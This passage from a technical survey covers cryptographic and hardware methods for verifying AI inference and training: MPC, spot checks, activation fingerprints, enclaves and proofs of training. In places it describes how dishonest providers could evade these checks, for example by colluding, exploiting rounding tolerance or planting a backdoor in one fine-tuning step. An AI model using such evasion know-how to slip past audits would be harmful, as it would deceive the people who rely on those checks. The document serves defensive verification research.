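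The drawback is that the keys are large and each works only once. Xue and colleagues put the keys at 17.1 gigabytes for a single pass of 128 tokens through BERT-base and 256 gigabytes per query for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The keys for one Llama 2 query are about 18 times the size of the model's weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

### How many parties, and who must not collude

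Non-collusion is the assumption that fewer than a stated number of the parties pool what they know. The number depends on the arrangement.

| Parties | Who could recover the secrets by colluding |
|---|---|
| The user and the developer compute directly | Nobody but the two owners of the secrets |
| Two servers and a dealer | The two servers, or the dealer and either server |
| Three servers with an honest majority | Any two of the three |
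| Any number of servers with additive shares | All of them together |

In the last row, the shares add up to the secret and a trusted source supplies the triples. Adding a tenth server makes collusion harder, but requires more messages and adds another server that can fail.

An honest-majority protocol requires most of the parties to be honest. Tang and colleagues describe a three-party version, Trio, which uses two random masks. Suppose a model weight is 3 and the masks are 10 and 20. The first party gets both masks, the second gets 3 + 20 = 23 and the mask 10, and the third gets 3 + 10 = 13 and the mask 20. No party can work out the weight alone, but any two can together. Because the parties hold some of the same values, each does about twice as many multiplications as in an ordinary run, instead of three times as many.

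Most MPC protocols for deep learning support no more than four parties, according to *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own protocol supports more by using Shamir's scheme, in which the shares are points on a polynomial and the secret is its value at another point. Packing several secrets into one polynomial makes the protocol faster but reduces the number of colluding parties it can withstand. With 11 parties, packing three secrets together lowers that number from five to three.

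Computing directly between the user and the developer is the easiest arrangement to trust, because either could collude only by giving away its own secret. It could suit an auditor with secret test questions and a developer with secret weights. However, it is usually slower because no helper prepares triples or keys.

### Privacy without integrity

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, while a malicious party may also depart from it. Of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' review, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. It is unclear what the other three assume.

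The difference matters for verification. In the first example, Company A's share of the output was 66. If it reports 67 instead, the user gets 23 and cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Company A can do this without knowing the true output. Zhou and colleagues observe that research on cryptographic inference generally assumes a curious provider, whereas a user who asks for verification worries about a dishonest one.

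Cheating can also break the privacy of semi-honest protocols. Suppose Company A secretly adds 1 to its share of the first weight. The output then changes by the value of the first input, so it stays correct only if that input is 0. If Company A can find out whether the user got a correct answer, perhaps because the user complains, it learns something about the prompt. Xue and colleagues list this kind of leak, called selective failure, among the attacks that a single compromised server can carry out.

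Protocols with malicious security usually give every shared number a tag, which is also shared. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, which the companies hold only as shares. With a key of 10, the output 22 has the tag 220, which is 18 modulo 101. To change 22 to 23 without detection, Company A must add 10 to the tag, but it doesn't know the key and has one chance in 101 of guessing it. Xue and colleagues use three separate tags and a prime modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1, which makes an undetected change extremely unlikely.

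The same tags would be weak modulo 2⁶⁴. A cheating party who adds 2⁶³ to a number must change the number's tag by 0 if the key is even or by 2⁶³ if it is odd, so a guess succeeds half the time. Protocols that use this convenient modulus need a different kind of check.

The checks also increase the amount of data needed. Xue and colleagues estimate that a malicious-secure pass through BERT-base with a dealer needs 37.6 gigabytes of one-time material, compared with 17.1 gigabytes in the semi-honest case. Based on a performance model rather than measurements of a working system, they estimate that the malicious-secure pass would take 43.9 seconds, including 37.6 seconds to distribute the material.

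In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report better results with three parties. On a transformer block, their protocol was up to 5.3 times faster than earlier malicious-secure ones and sent up to 4.3 times less data. They also report that its online speed on full BERT and GPT-2 models matches or beats that of several semi-honest systems, but these models are tiny by current standards, and online speed excludes the time spent on preparation. In *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a "performance collapse" in earlier malicious-secure systems on large models. Communication in their system grows in proportion to the number of parties rather than its square, and the system ran up to 18.9 times faster than those they compared it with.

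A malicious party can still stop the computation. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) gives the example of a participant who refuses to send data. The user then gets no answer, though the data stay private. Most malicious-secure systems, including Xue and colleagues', do not prevent this.

The tags also don't show that the companies ran the right model. Malicious security guarantees that the parties correctly compute the agreed function on the inputs they received, but a developer can hand out shares of (3, 6) instead of (3, 5). The companies would then compute 24, and every tag would be correct. They must also check the shares against the developer's published commitment to rule this out, which takes an extra computation on secret data.

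Even then, the result normally convinces only the participants. A company that followed the protocol knows that the check passed and that it didn't help the other company cheat. A regulator who reads the messages afterwards can't rule out that the two companies colluded, because together they can work out the key. With a key of 10, they can give the false output 23 its correct tag, 28. The regulator must either take part in the computation or trust at least one of the companies, unless the parties also jointly produce a proof that anyone can check.

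### What makes non-collusion credible

If an employee of Company B emails the number 59 to an employee of Company A, the weight is no longer secret. The servers still exchange the same messages, the output is correct and the tags pass, so the developer would find nothing unusual in any of the protocol's logs. Malicious security doesn't help, because it detects changes to the computation and the colluders haven't made any.

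The leak can also happen years later, for example if Company B keeps its shares after the contract ends and Company A then buys Company B. Company A could reconstruct any prompts whose shares both companies kept. If they kept shares of the weights, combining them once would expose the whole model permanently.

Refreshing the shares gives some protection against thieves who break into one company at a time. Company A adds a random number, say 40, to its share and Company B subtracts it, so 200 and 59 become 240 and 19. A thief who stole 200 before the change and 19 after can't combine them to get the weight. But both companies must delete their old shares, and neither can prove that it has done so.

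Nobody can observe non-collusion directly, so the case for it has to rest on the parties' interests and circumstances. Pentyala and colleagues suggest using two independent cloud providers, or the model's owner and an independent organization. The second arrangement protects the weights well because nobody can recover them without the owner's help. It protects users' prompts less well because the owner might want them and would have to corrupt only one other organization to get them.

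Separate companies may also be less independent than they look. Tang and colleagues describe parties that run as virtual machines in the cloud. If one cloud company owns all the machines, its staff may be able to copy every share, even if different companies rent them. If the parties run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them. A government with authority over all the parties could also order them to hand over their shares. The dealer needs the same scrutiny as the servers.

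Contracts and fines make collusion riskier only if it can be detected. The best safeguard is probably to include a party that a leak would badly harm, such as a competitor of the other company or a public body whose reputation depends on its independence. Such parties are likely to run their own data centres in different places, and MPC is slower over longer distances. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for a pass through BERT-base on two GPUs, one for each party. They projected 3.4 seconds if a local network connects the parties and 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network with a round-trip delay of only 4 milliseconds.

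### How far MPC inference has come

*Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ran LLaMA-7B across three parties and generated one token in less than five minutes. When the preprint appeared in 2023, this was the largest model run under full cryptographic protection in Das and colleagues' review. The largest a year earlier had 0.34 billion parameters. SIGMA raised the record to 13 billion in 2024 with function secret sharing on GPUs, and the record has not changed since.

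Systems have run larger models only with some compromise. One ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion are used for each token, and another ran a 70-billion-parameter model by encrypting only part of it. Other schemes save time by shuffling intermediate values or splitting the model without full encryption, but these have proved unsafe. Das and colleagues point to 2026 attacks that recovered weights from a shuffling scheme and inputs from a split model.

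FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues, is among the most recent improvements on SIGMA. They tested both systems on two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, with semi-honest parties and a dealer. FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on BERT and GPT models, mostly because it computes softmax, GELU and normalization faster. On larger models it was 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast. A pass of 64 tokens through LLaMA-7B took 8.9 seconds with FuseFSS and 10.9 seconds with SIGMA.

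Those times exclude generating and sending the keys, which came to 134 gigabytes for that pass. Generating them took about five seconds, but sending them would take more than two minutes at one gigabyte per second, the speed Ma and colleagues assume for a local network. A dealer can send keys ahead of time when demand is low, but a busy service would soon use them up.

FuseFSS also treats the model's weights as public by default, so both companies have a full copy and only the prompt and the values computed from it are secret. This is useful to someone who wants to send private questions to an open model, but it doesn't protect a developer's closed model. Ma and colleagues say their method can be combined with secret weights, but the matrix products would then need triples and take longer.

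It is hard to say which system is best. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems in their review on eight points, including the model, the privacy goal, the assumptions about the parties and how overhead is measured. Only one pair matched on all eight, because the later system's developers had reimplemented the earlier one. The developers of those two systems still disagree about whether to count the user's preparation time.

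Das and colleagues also used the published measurements to project the resources that much larger models would need. The table shows the time for one pass through the model, which generates one token. BumbleBee, a 2025 system, runs between two parties without a dealer.

| System | Published, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two servers and a dealer) | 23–38 seconds | About 115 seconds | About 384 seconds |
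| SIGMA's keys for each query | 255–419 gigabytes | About 1.4 terabytes | About 4.9 terabytes |
| PUMA (three servers) | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee (two parties) | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours |

An ordinary server takes tens of milliseconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. The rows don't rank the systems fairly, because SIGMA ran on GPUs and BumbleBee on ordinary processors. SIGMA's times also exclude delivering its keys. Das and colleagues estimate that sending 1.4 terabytes of keys would take about 20 minutes over a fast local network, far longer than the pass itself. At the same speed, 4.9 terabytes would take about 70 minutes.

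At the projected rates, SIGMA would take about 32 hours and use about 1.5 petabytes of keys to generate a 300-token answer with a 405-billion-parameter model. PUMA would take more than a month.

These projections are rough. Das and colleagues predicted SIGMA's time on the 13-billion-parameter model from its results on smaller models, with an error of 7.7%. But 405 billion parameters is 31 times the size of the largest model in the data, and a real system might run out of memory or need a different method well before reaching that size. They therefore trust the order of magnitude but not the exact times. Better GPUs would help only until the network became the limit. At 70 billion parameters, the three systems in the table would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit connection.

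## Spot checks and combinations of methods

Proving every answer takes a lot of computing, and a verifier may only want to know whether a provider cheats regularly. A random sample is enough for that. Suppose a provider falsifies a fraction f of its answers, for example by running a cheaper model, and the verifier checks k answers at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest answer, so the chance of finding at least one false answer is

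1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 1% and k is 300, then 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the provider. The total number of answers makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion answers as for ten thousand.

The formula assumes that a check always spots a false answer. If a check spots only a fraction d of false answers, f·d replaces f. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that falsifies 10% of its answers and a check that spots 1% of the false ones. The verifier then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer.

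Sampling is unlikely to catch rare cheating. If a provider falsifies one answer in a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding a false answer, and a 95% chance would require about three million checks. Sampling is therefore better suited to catching providers that cheat to save money, because they must cheat often to save much. Guo and colleagues assume that such a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. Sampling offers little protection against someone who wants to alter one important answer.

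Spot checks can also fail honest providers. If 0.1% of honest answers fail the check, perhaps because of rounding, a verifier who makes 300 checks has a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure from an honest provider. The verifier needs either an exact check or a rule for how many failures to tolerate.

### Choosing the sample

A provider that knows which answers the verifier will check can compute those correctly and falsify the rest. The provider therefore has to commit to a log of its answers before anyone picks the sample. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of independent hosts, the sample depends on random numbers that nobody computes until all the commitments are public.

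The provider must not influence the choice of sample either. If a hash of the log determined the sample, the provider could privately try different versions of the log, as a prover can with the Fiat–Shamir transform. After falsifying 1% of its answers, it would need only about 20 attempts to find a version in which all 300 checks missed the false answers.

In Guo and colleagues' system, the auditor poses as a customer, sends its own questions, and asks for proofs after it receives the answers. It never has to read real customers' prompts, but the provider must be unable to tell the auditor's questions from those of customers. A provider could easily recognize a list of well-known test questions sent from a single account.

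Sampling can't detect false answers that the provider leaves out of the log. If a provider falsified 100 answers out of 10,000 and logged only the other 9,900, every check would pass. To address this, the provider can give each user a signed receipt, so that the user's software can look for the request in the committed log. A receipt for a request that isn't there is good evidence of an omission. Song objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion, which is a reason not to rely on it as evidence that the answer was correct, but doesn't weaken it as evidence of an omission.

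A verifier can also sample within a single answer. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to a whole run and then proves randomly chosen chunks of it, along with the input and the output. This works well when most of the chunks are wrong because the prover ran a cheaper model. But a prover that falsifies only one chunk out of 80 escapes detection nine times out of ten if the verifier checks eight.

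### Recomputation and fingerprints

In recomputation, the verifier reruns the model on machines it trusts and compares the results. The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have all of these. Recomputation can still help a developer check a company that hosts its model, or help anyone check the host of an open model.

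The verifier can feed the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass instead of generating the answer again. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, estimate that this gives three to five times the throughput of generation. Because rounding makes honest runs differ slightly, their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from the one the verifier would have chosen.

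Common serving software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and chooses the token with the highest total. The random number depends on the seed and the temperature. With the same seed, the verifier gets nearly the same totals. If it calculates 7.31 for one token and 7.30 for the token the provider chose, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. A gap of 3 would be suspicious, and so would a high average gap over many tokens.

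Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the stored attention values took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method tolerates differences between GPUs, which can let some cheating go undetected. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted runs on two types of GPU as honest, their standard score no longer reliably detected a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, on the 30-billion-parameter model. One widely used program for running models differed from their reference about as much as the 8-bit compression did, so they left the program out of the honest group. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, because statistics alone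 can't determine this.

Users of open models can apply Token-DiFR today by requesting answers at temperature 0, which requires no seed. However, a dishonest host could run the right model only for those requests.

Activation fingerprints compare the model's intermediate values, called activations, instead of its output text. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact record of the activations, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier, who again needs the weights, recomputes the activations and checks that they are close enough to the record. In the paper's tests on several types of GPU, this method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

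Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC fails to detect small changes such as compression because it uses a single threshold for all models. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and sent 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods for the same accuracy.

A fingerprint shows that the right model has processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could write an answer with a small model, run the large model over it and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the host would still have to pay to run the large model. But by their own figures, reading text is several times cheaper than writing it, so the host might save money. Using Token-DiFR as well would close this gap, since it checks the choice of each token.

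Guo and colleagues' system works for closed models because only the provider needs the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model and, while serving each request, commits to the scores used to choose each token. If the auditor selects that request, the provider proves how far those scores are from the scores the full-precision model would give for the same text. The auditor then examines these distances across many requests. The provider can keep its ordinary floating-point software, and throughput reportedly falls by about 1%.

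### Opening a random path through the run

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce the prover's work by checking only one random path through the model. The prover commits to the trace of the computation. The verifier picks a number in the output at random, and the prover opens it along with all the activations and weights that produced it. The verifier checks the arithmetic, picks one of those activations at random and repeats the test one layer earlier, continuing back to the prompt.

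On Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. Checking took about 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. The proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. The verifier needs only a commitment to the weights, but each proof reveals some of the weights. For example, the prover would have to reveal both of the small model's weights for the verifier to check its output of 22.

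The guarantee is much weaker than zkLLM's. Anchuri and colleagues call it other-model soundness, meaning that the check catches a server that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's real trace. They compared Llama-2-7B with its closely related chat version and found measurable differences on every path they tested. They also tried several ways of forging a trace for a false output, and none succeeded on millions of paths. Better forgeries may exist, and Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

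A server could cheat, for example, by changing a single number in the middle of the run and computing everything after it correctly. The verifier would notice only if its path went through that number. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, as in Llama-2-7B, the chance of that is at most 1 in 4,096. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take about 12,000 paths and perhaps 40 gigabytes of proofs.

### Disputes between two provers

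In refereed delegation, two provers hold the weights and run the same request. If their answers agree, the verifier accepts. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step where their traces differ and checks only that step.

The provers commit to their traces, and the referee searches for the first difference by comparing the entries at the midpoint. In Anchuri and colleagues' version, each entry includes a hash of everything before it, so the first difference is in the second half if the entries match and in the first half otherwise. The referee then repeats the comparison within that half, which takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. The referee needs only the commitment to the weights and the few weights used in the disputed step.

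The referee always reaches the right result if at least one prover is honest. If both lie in the same way, nobody raises a dispute.

Rounding could make two honest provers disagree. *Verde* (2025), which covers training as well as inference, prevents this by fixing the order of the floating-point operations. *TAO* (2025) allows each operation some error and narrows the dispute to one operation. It then compares that operation's result with a mathematical limit on rounding error or, if the limit is too loose to be useful, uses a committee vote, which requires trust in the committee's members.

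Song rejects refereed delegation for a single closed provider because nobody else has a copy of the model to run. Refereed delegation might suit a developer that already rents machines from two data-centre companies, but the developer would pay twice for every request, or at least for every request in a sample.

### An enclave that checks an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs have no confidential mode. *Slalom* (2018) introduced a way to use them safely. An enclave on the CPU sends large matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and checks the results with Freivalds' algorithm, which is much faster than doing the multiplications itself.

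Suppose the small model has a second output with weights (1, 2). For the input (4, 2), the GPU should return 22 and 8. The enclave picks two random multipliers, say 2 and 7, and combines the two rows of weights:

2·(3, 5) + 7·(1, 2) = (13, 24)

On the input (4, 2), the combined row gives 13·4 + 24·2 = 100. The GPU's outputs, combined in the same way, give 2·22 + 7·8 = 100, so they pass. If the GPU had returned 23 instead of 22, the total would have been 102.

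For two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, the test takes a few million multiplications, about as many as a sumcheck. *Maverick* (2026) notes that the test saves nothing when the model multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as it does when it writes one token for one user. The enclave can avoid this problem by calculating (13, 24) once and using it for every input, as long as the multipliers stay secret. A GPU that knew them could pass the test with a wrong answer, such as 29 and 6, which also gives 100.

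Language models are harder to split this way than older networks because moving attention's large table of scores between the GPU and the enclave causes a major delay for long prompts. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore let the GPU do the softmax as well and have the enclave check it. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the older split for prompts of 6,000 tokens, and 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running everything in the enclave. zkLLM was about a hundred times slower.

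The paper does not compare its design with a GPU in confidential mode, which loses only a few per cent of its throughput when the software is configured well. The design is most useful for people who have GPUs without this mode or don't want to trust NVIDIA's protections. It protects integrity but not confidentiality, because the GPU sees the weights and the data.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that uses a similar split to keep prompts private. The cloud provider's GPU holds the weights, and the customer's enclave holds the data. The enclave adds a mask to anything it sends to the GPU and later subtracts the mask's effect.

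Suppose the GPU holds the weights (3, 5). The enclave could first send it the public vector (1, 2), for which the GPU returns 13. To hide the input (4, 2), the enclave picks a secret multiplier, such as 10, and adds 10·(1, 2) = (10, 20) to the input. The GPU receives (14, 22) and returns 152. The enclave subtracts 10·13 and gets 22, the output for (4, 2), without receiving the weights.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, an attack that recovered about 98% of the words in unprotected prompts recovered 1.3% with *Talaria*. The small example still leaks information. The mask is known to be a multiple of (1, 2), so the GPU can calculate 2·14 − 22 = 6, which equals 2·4 − 2. This kind of leak occurs whenever a system builds its masks from fewer public vectors than the data has dimensions, as *Talaria* does. An attack designed to use the leak might recover more than the attacks Huang and colleagues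 tested.

*Talaria* also doesn't check the GPU's work. If the GPU returned 153, the enclave would calculate 23 and pass it on. Huang and colleagues assume the provider follows the protocol and leave verification to future work.

### Adding proofs to enclaves and to MPC

A provider could run every request in an enclave and produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the answers. The enclave would sign a record of each answer, and the verifier would choose the sample after the provider had committed to the records. If the enclave works, every answer is correct. If somebody has broken it, the proofs should still expose regular cheating. When 1% of the answers are false, 300 checks have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The enclave could also number its records, so that a missing one leaves a gap. For its answers to match the proofs, the enclave would have to run the integer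 model, or the check would have to allow for rounding.

The proofs would do nothing for confidentiality, because every proof would still pass after an intruder had copied the weights.

Companies that run a model under MPC can also produce a proof together. Each company holds shares of the weights and of the trace, and a sumcheck is mostly additions and multiplications, which MPC can handle. Commitments based on elliptic curves work well, because each company can commit to its own shares and the commitments add up to a commitment to the real values. Hash-based commitments are much slower to compute this way, because the companies would have to run the hash function under MPC.

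Anyone can check the finished proof, including a regulator who trusts none of the companies. If all the companies colluded, they could steal the weights, but they still couldn't prove a false output. However, they have to generate the proof under MPC, which adds MPC's overhead to that of the proof itself.

MPC can also be used to build a proof with only one real prover. Ishai and colleagues introduced this method, called MPC-in-the-head, in 2007. The prover simulates all the parties and commits to a record of what each one saw. The verifier then opens some of these records and checks that they are consistent. The method doesn't need to assume that the parties won't collude, because they are all simulated. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes the method as too demanding for language models, since the prover has to simulate every party and repeat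 the whole computation several times.

### Hiding test tokens in a private prompt

The same paper describes a method that needs less computation, for users who already hide their prompts with MPC or a similar technique. The user inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt and sets the attention so that the test tokens and the real prompt can't affect each other. The provider processes everything without seeing which tokens are tests. The user then compares the scores for the test tokens with a list calculated beforehand by a trusted party.

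The scores identify a model precisely. Honest runs differed from each other by at most 10.9 on the paper's measure of distance, while a model trained for one extra step differed by at least 471. The user doesn't need the weights, but the method assumes they are public.

A provider has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing where the three tests are in a 100-token prompt. Skipping some of the tokens is an easier way to cheat. If the provider skips one at random, it passes 97% of the time but saves almost no computation. If it skips half, it passes about 12% of the time, and it has to pass again for every token it generates.

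The check works only if the prompt stays private. If two MPC servers pooled their shares, they could find the three test tokens, run the right model on those and return anything for the rest.

### When one assumption is enough

| Combination | What keeps the answers correct | What keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave that checks an ordinary GPU | The enclave | Nothing |
| Enclave with sampled proofs | The enclave, or the proofs if cheating is frequent | The enclave |
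| Proof made jointly under MPC | The proof | Non-collusion |
| Test tokens under MPC | Non-collusion and distinctive scores together | Nothing (the weights are public) |
| Two provers and a referee | Either prover | Both provers |

The test tokens work only if both of their assumptions hold, whereas the referee works if at least one prover is honest. If one assumption has a 10% chance of failing and the other has an independent 5% chance, a system that needs both has a 14.5% chance of failing, while a system that needs only one has a 0.5% chance.

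The failures may be related, though. For example, attestations and curve-based proofs both depend on elliptic curves, so combining them would give no protection if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken. A hash-based proof such as FlashProve's would be a better choice to combine with an enclave.

An arrangement that improves integrity can also weaken confidentiality. With two provers, a false answer is exposed as long as one company is honest, but either company could leak the weights. To make a thief defeat two protections, a developer could split the weights between two companies under MPC and have each keep its shares in an enclave. Even if the companies colluded, their staff would still have to break into the enclaves. But MPC has far higher overhead than an enclave alone.

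## Proving claims about training

A proof of inference links an answer to committed weights, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. A developer might claim that a model was trained only on licensed text, or that its training stayed below a legal limit on computation. To check either claim, a verifier needs evidence about the training run that produced the weights.

Training repeats one kind of step a very large number of times. The model processes a batch of text, and the training program calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each next token. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The optimizer uses these results, called gradients, to adjust the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so each step also depends on this optimizer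 state.

Allen and colleagues consider training much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. A run on 15 trillion tokens, with 15 million tokens in each batch, takes a million steps. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange gradients at every step, so one dishonest chip can affect all the weights. A trillion-parameter model and its optimizer state take up about 10 terabytes, at two bytes per weight and four for each of the optimizer's two running averages, so saving them after every step would require about 10 exabytes of storage.

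### A chain of checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state. If W_t stands for the weights after step t and S_t for the optimizer state, the claim about one step is

(W_t, S_t) = U(W_(t−1), S_(t−1), B_t, r_t)

U is the update procedure, B_t is the batch of data and r_t is any randomness. The prover commits to every checkpoint from W_0 to W_T and to every batch, and claims that the equation holds at every step.

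Suppose the small model starts with the weights (1, 4), and a training example has the input (4, 2) and the target output 22. The model's output is 4·1 + 2·4 = 12, an error of −10. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times each input, or (−40, −20). The optimizer subtracts a twentieth of the gradient from the weights, which become (3, 5), so the output is now 22.

Checking this step shows that (1, 4) and the training example lead to (3, 5), but not where (1, 4) came from. If a verifier checks every step, and W_0 consists of random numbers from a public seed, the steps together account for the final weights. The parties also need to agree in advance how to choose the batches, because a prover that can choose freely can try many orders and keep the model it prefers.

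Checking a random sample of training steps gives a weaker result. As with sampled answers, it works well against a company that skips many steps to save money, but it will probably miss a single false step, which is enough to replace the model with a completely different one. A verifier could first check the steps where the weights changed most, but a dishonest company could spread the change over many steps.

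### Training transcripts and sampled replay

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how the run produced a snapshot. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the idea of this training transcript, a record of the data, code and checkpoints. One of their tests relies on memorization, since a model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen.

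An older method, Proof-of-Learning (2021), has the verifier repeat selected updates and compare the resulting weights. The verifier has to tolerate some rounding error, but starting each check from a committed checkpoint stops the error from building up over the whole run.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked these methods with small changes to the gradients, designed to alter chosen predictions while passing the checks. Proof-of-Learning and the memorization test each failed in at least one setting. Their system compares gradients instead of weights, because later operations such as clipping can make a change harder to detect. Before training, they run the same procedure on different GPUs to measure how much gradients differ without tampering. They then set limits for the whole distribution of differences, since an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

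None of the attacks tested got past OVIG, and honest runs failed at most 1.1% of the checks. It added 14.3% to the computation needed for training. It needs far less storage than a full transcript because the provider can keep checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. However, OVIG isn't designed to catch changes that leave the gradients within its limits, or direct attacks on the optimizer state. It also requires an honest majority on the committee that repeats the steps, and it doesn't keep the data private from that committee.

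### AFTUNE: auditing a fine-tuning service

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Customers can pay a company to fine-tune its closed model on their data, but they never receive the weights, so they can't repeat any steps themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AFTUNE, which repeats samples of the work inside a CPU enclave at the provider.

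AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training on ordinary GPUs, the provider saves the activations and gradients that pass between blocks, along with the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block. It also sends the customer hashes of this data as training proceeds. The customer later picks some blocks for the enclave to check. For each one, the enclave compares the saved data with the hashes, repeats the computation and checks that the results match, allowing for rounding. Because the enclave works on one block at a time, it never has to hold the whole model.

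On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, full fine-tuning on 2,048 examples took 114.9 seconds without AFTUNE. With AFTUNE, using blocks of four layers and 16 steps, it took 128.1 seconds, 11% longer, and the provider had to store 179 gigabytes. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes. Checking one block took about two minutes. Smaller blocks took 30 seconds to check but raised the overhead to 28% and needed more storage. The overhead reached 36% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 83% on a vision model. Running all the training in a CPU enclave was far slower, with a small vision model taking 31 times as long to train.

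The chance of detection depends heavily on the kind of cheating. These are the figures that Jin and colleagues calculated for the Llama model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 36% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that read data | 98% |
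| Alters 10% of the weights in one step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

A customer who mainly fears tampered data should therefore check the blocks that read it. The last row is more worrying, because a provider could insert a back door in one step. The customer can check every block to be certain, but that takes much more work.

Allowing for rounding errors doesn't seem to help a cheat much during training. In AFTUNE's tests, harmful changes to the weights were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. AFTUNE can also check inference, where this allowance is more dangerous. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, some harmful changes to the activations were no larger than normal rounding errors, so the researchers recommend at least 32-bit precision.

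AFTUNE relies on the enclave being secure, and it takes the hash of the original model as its trusted starting point. It can show how a company fine-tuned a model, but not how the original was trained.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training steps

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave and hide both the weights and the data. Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but these covered only logistic regression, a very simple kind of model. In 2024, Kaizen proved complete training steps for VGG-11, an image model with 10 million parameters. Each step took 882 seconds to prove, but checking a proof took only 0.13 seconds. ZKAudit, from the same year, proves that a committed model was trained on committed data, then lets auditors ask further questions about both.

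Training proofs became possible for language models by covering much less training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved the forward pass, backward pass and update for LoRA on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one training step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments.

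*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured the same system, now called VeriLoRA, on a seven-billion-parameter model. For a text of 64 tokens, proving a step took 5,000 times as long as running it, and for 2,048 tokens it took 11,100 times as long. The proof for the longer text took 253 seconds, so a modest fine-tuning run with 10,000 such examples would take about a month to prove on one GPU.

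Memory is also a limit because the prover must account for every activation and gradient. According to Xia and colleagues, one step of the seven-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The same step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU.

LoRA also lets the prover commit to the original weights once and reuse that commitment at every step, because those weights never change. In full training every weight changes, so each step needs a new commitment to the entire model.

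A proof can also cover rules about the training data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) commit to each example's source and licence and count the examples from each source, so that the proof can enforce a quota. They report that proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step, but these times are hard to compare with zkLoRA's because Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported.

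### zkLLMPoT: proving the result instead of the run

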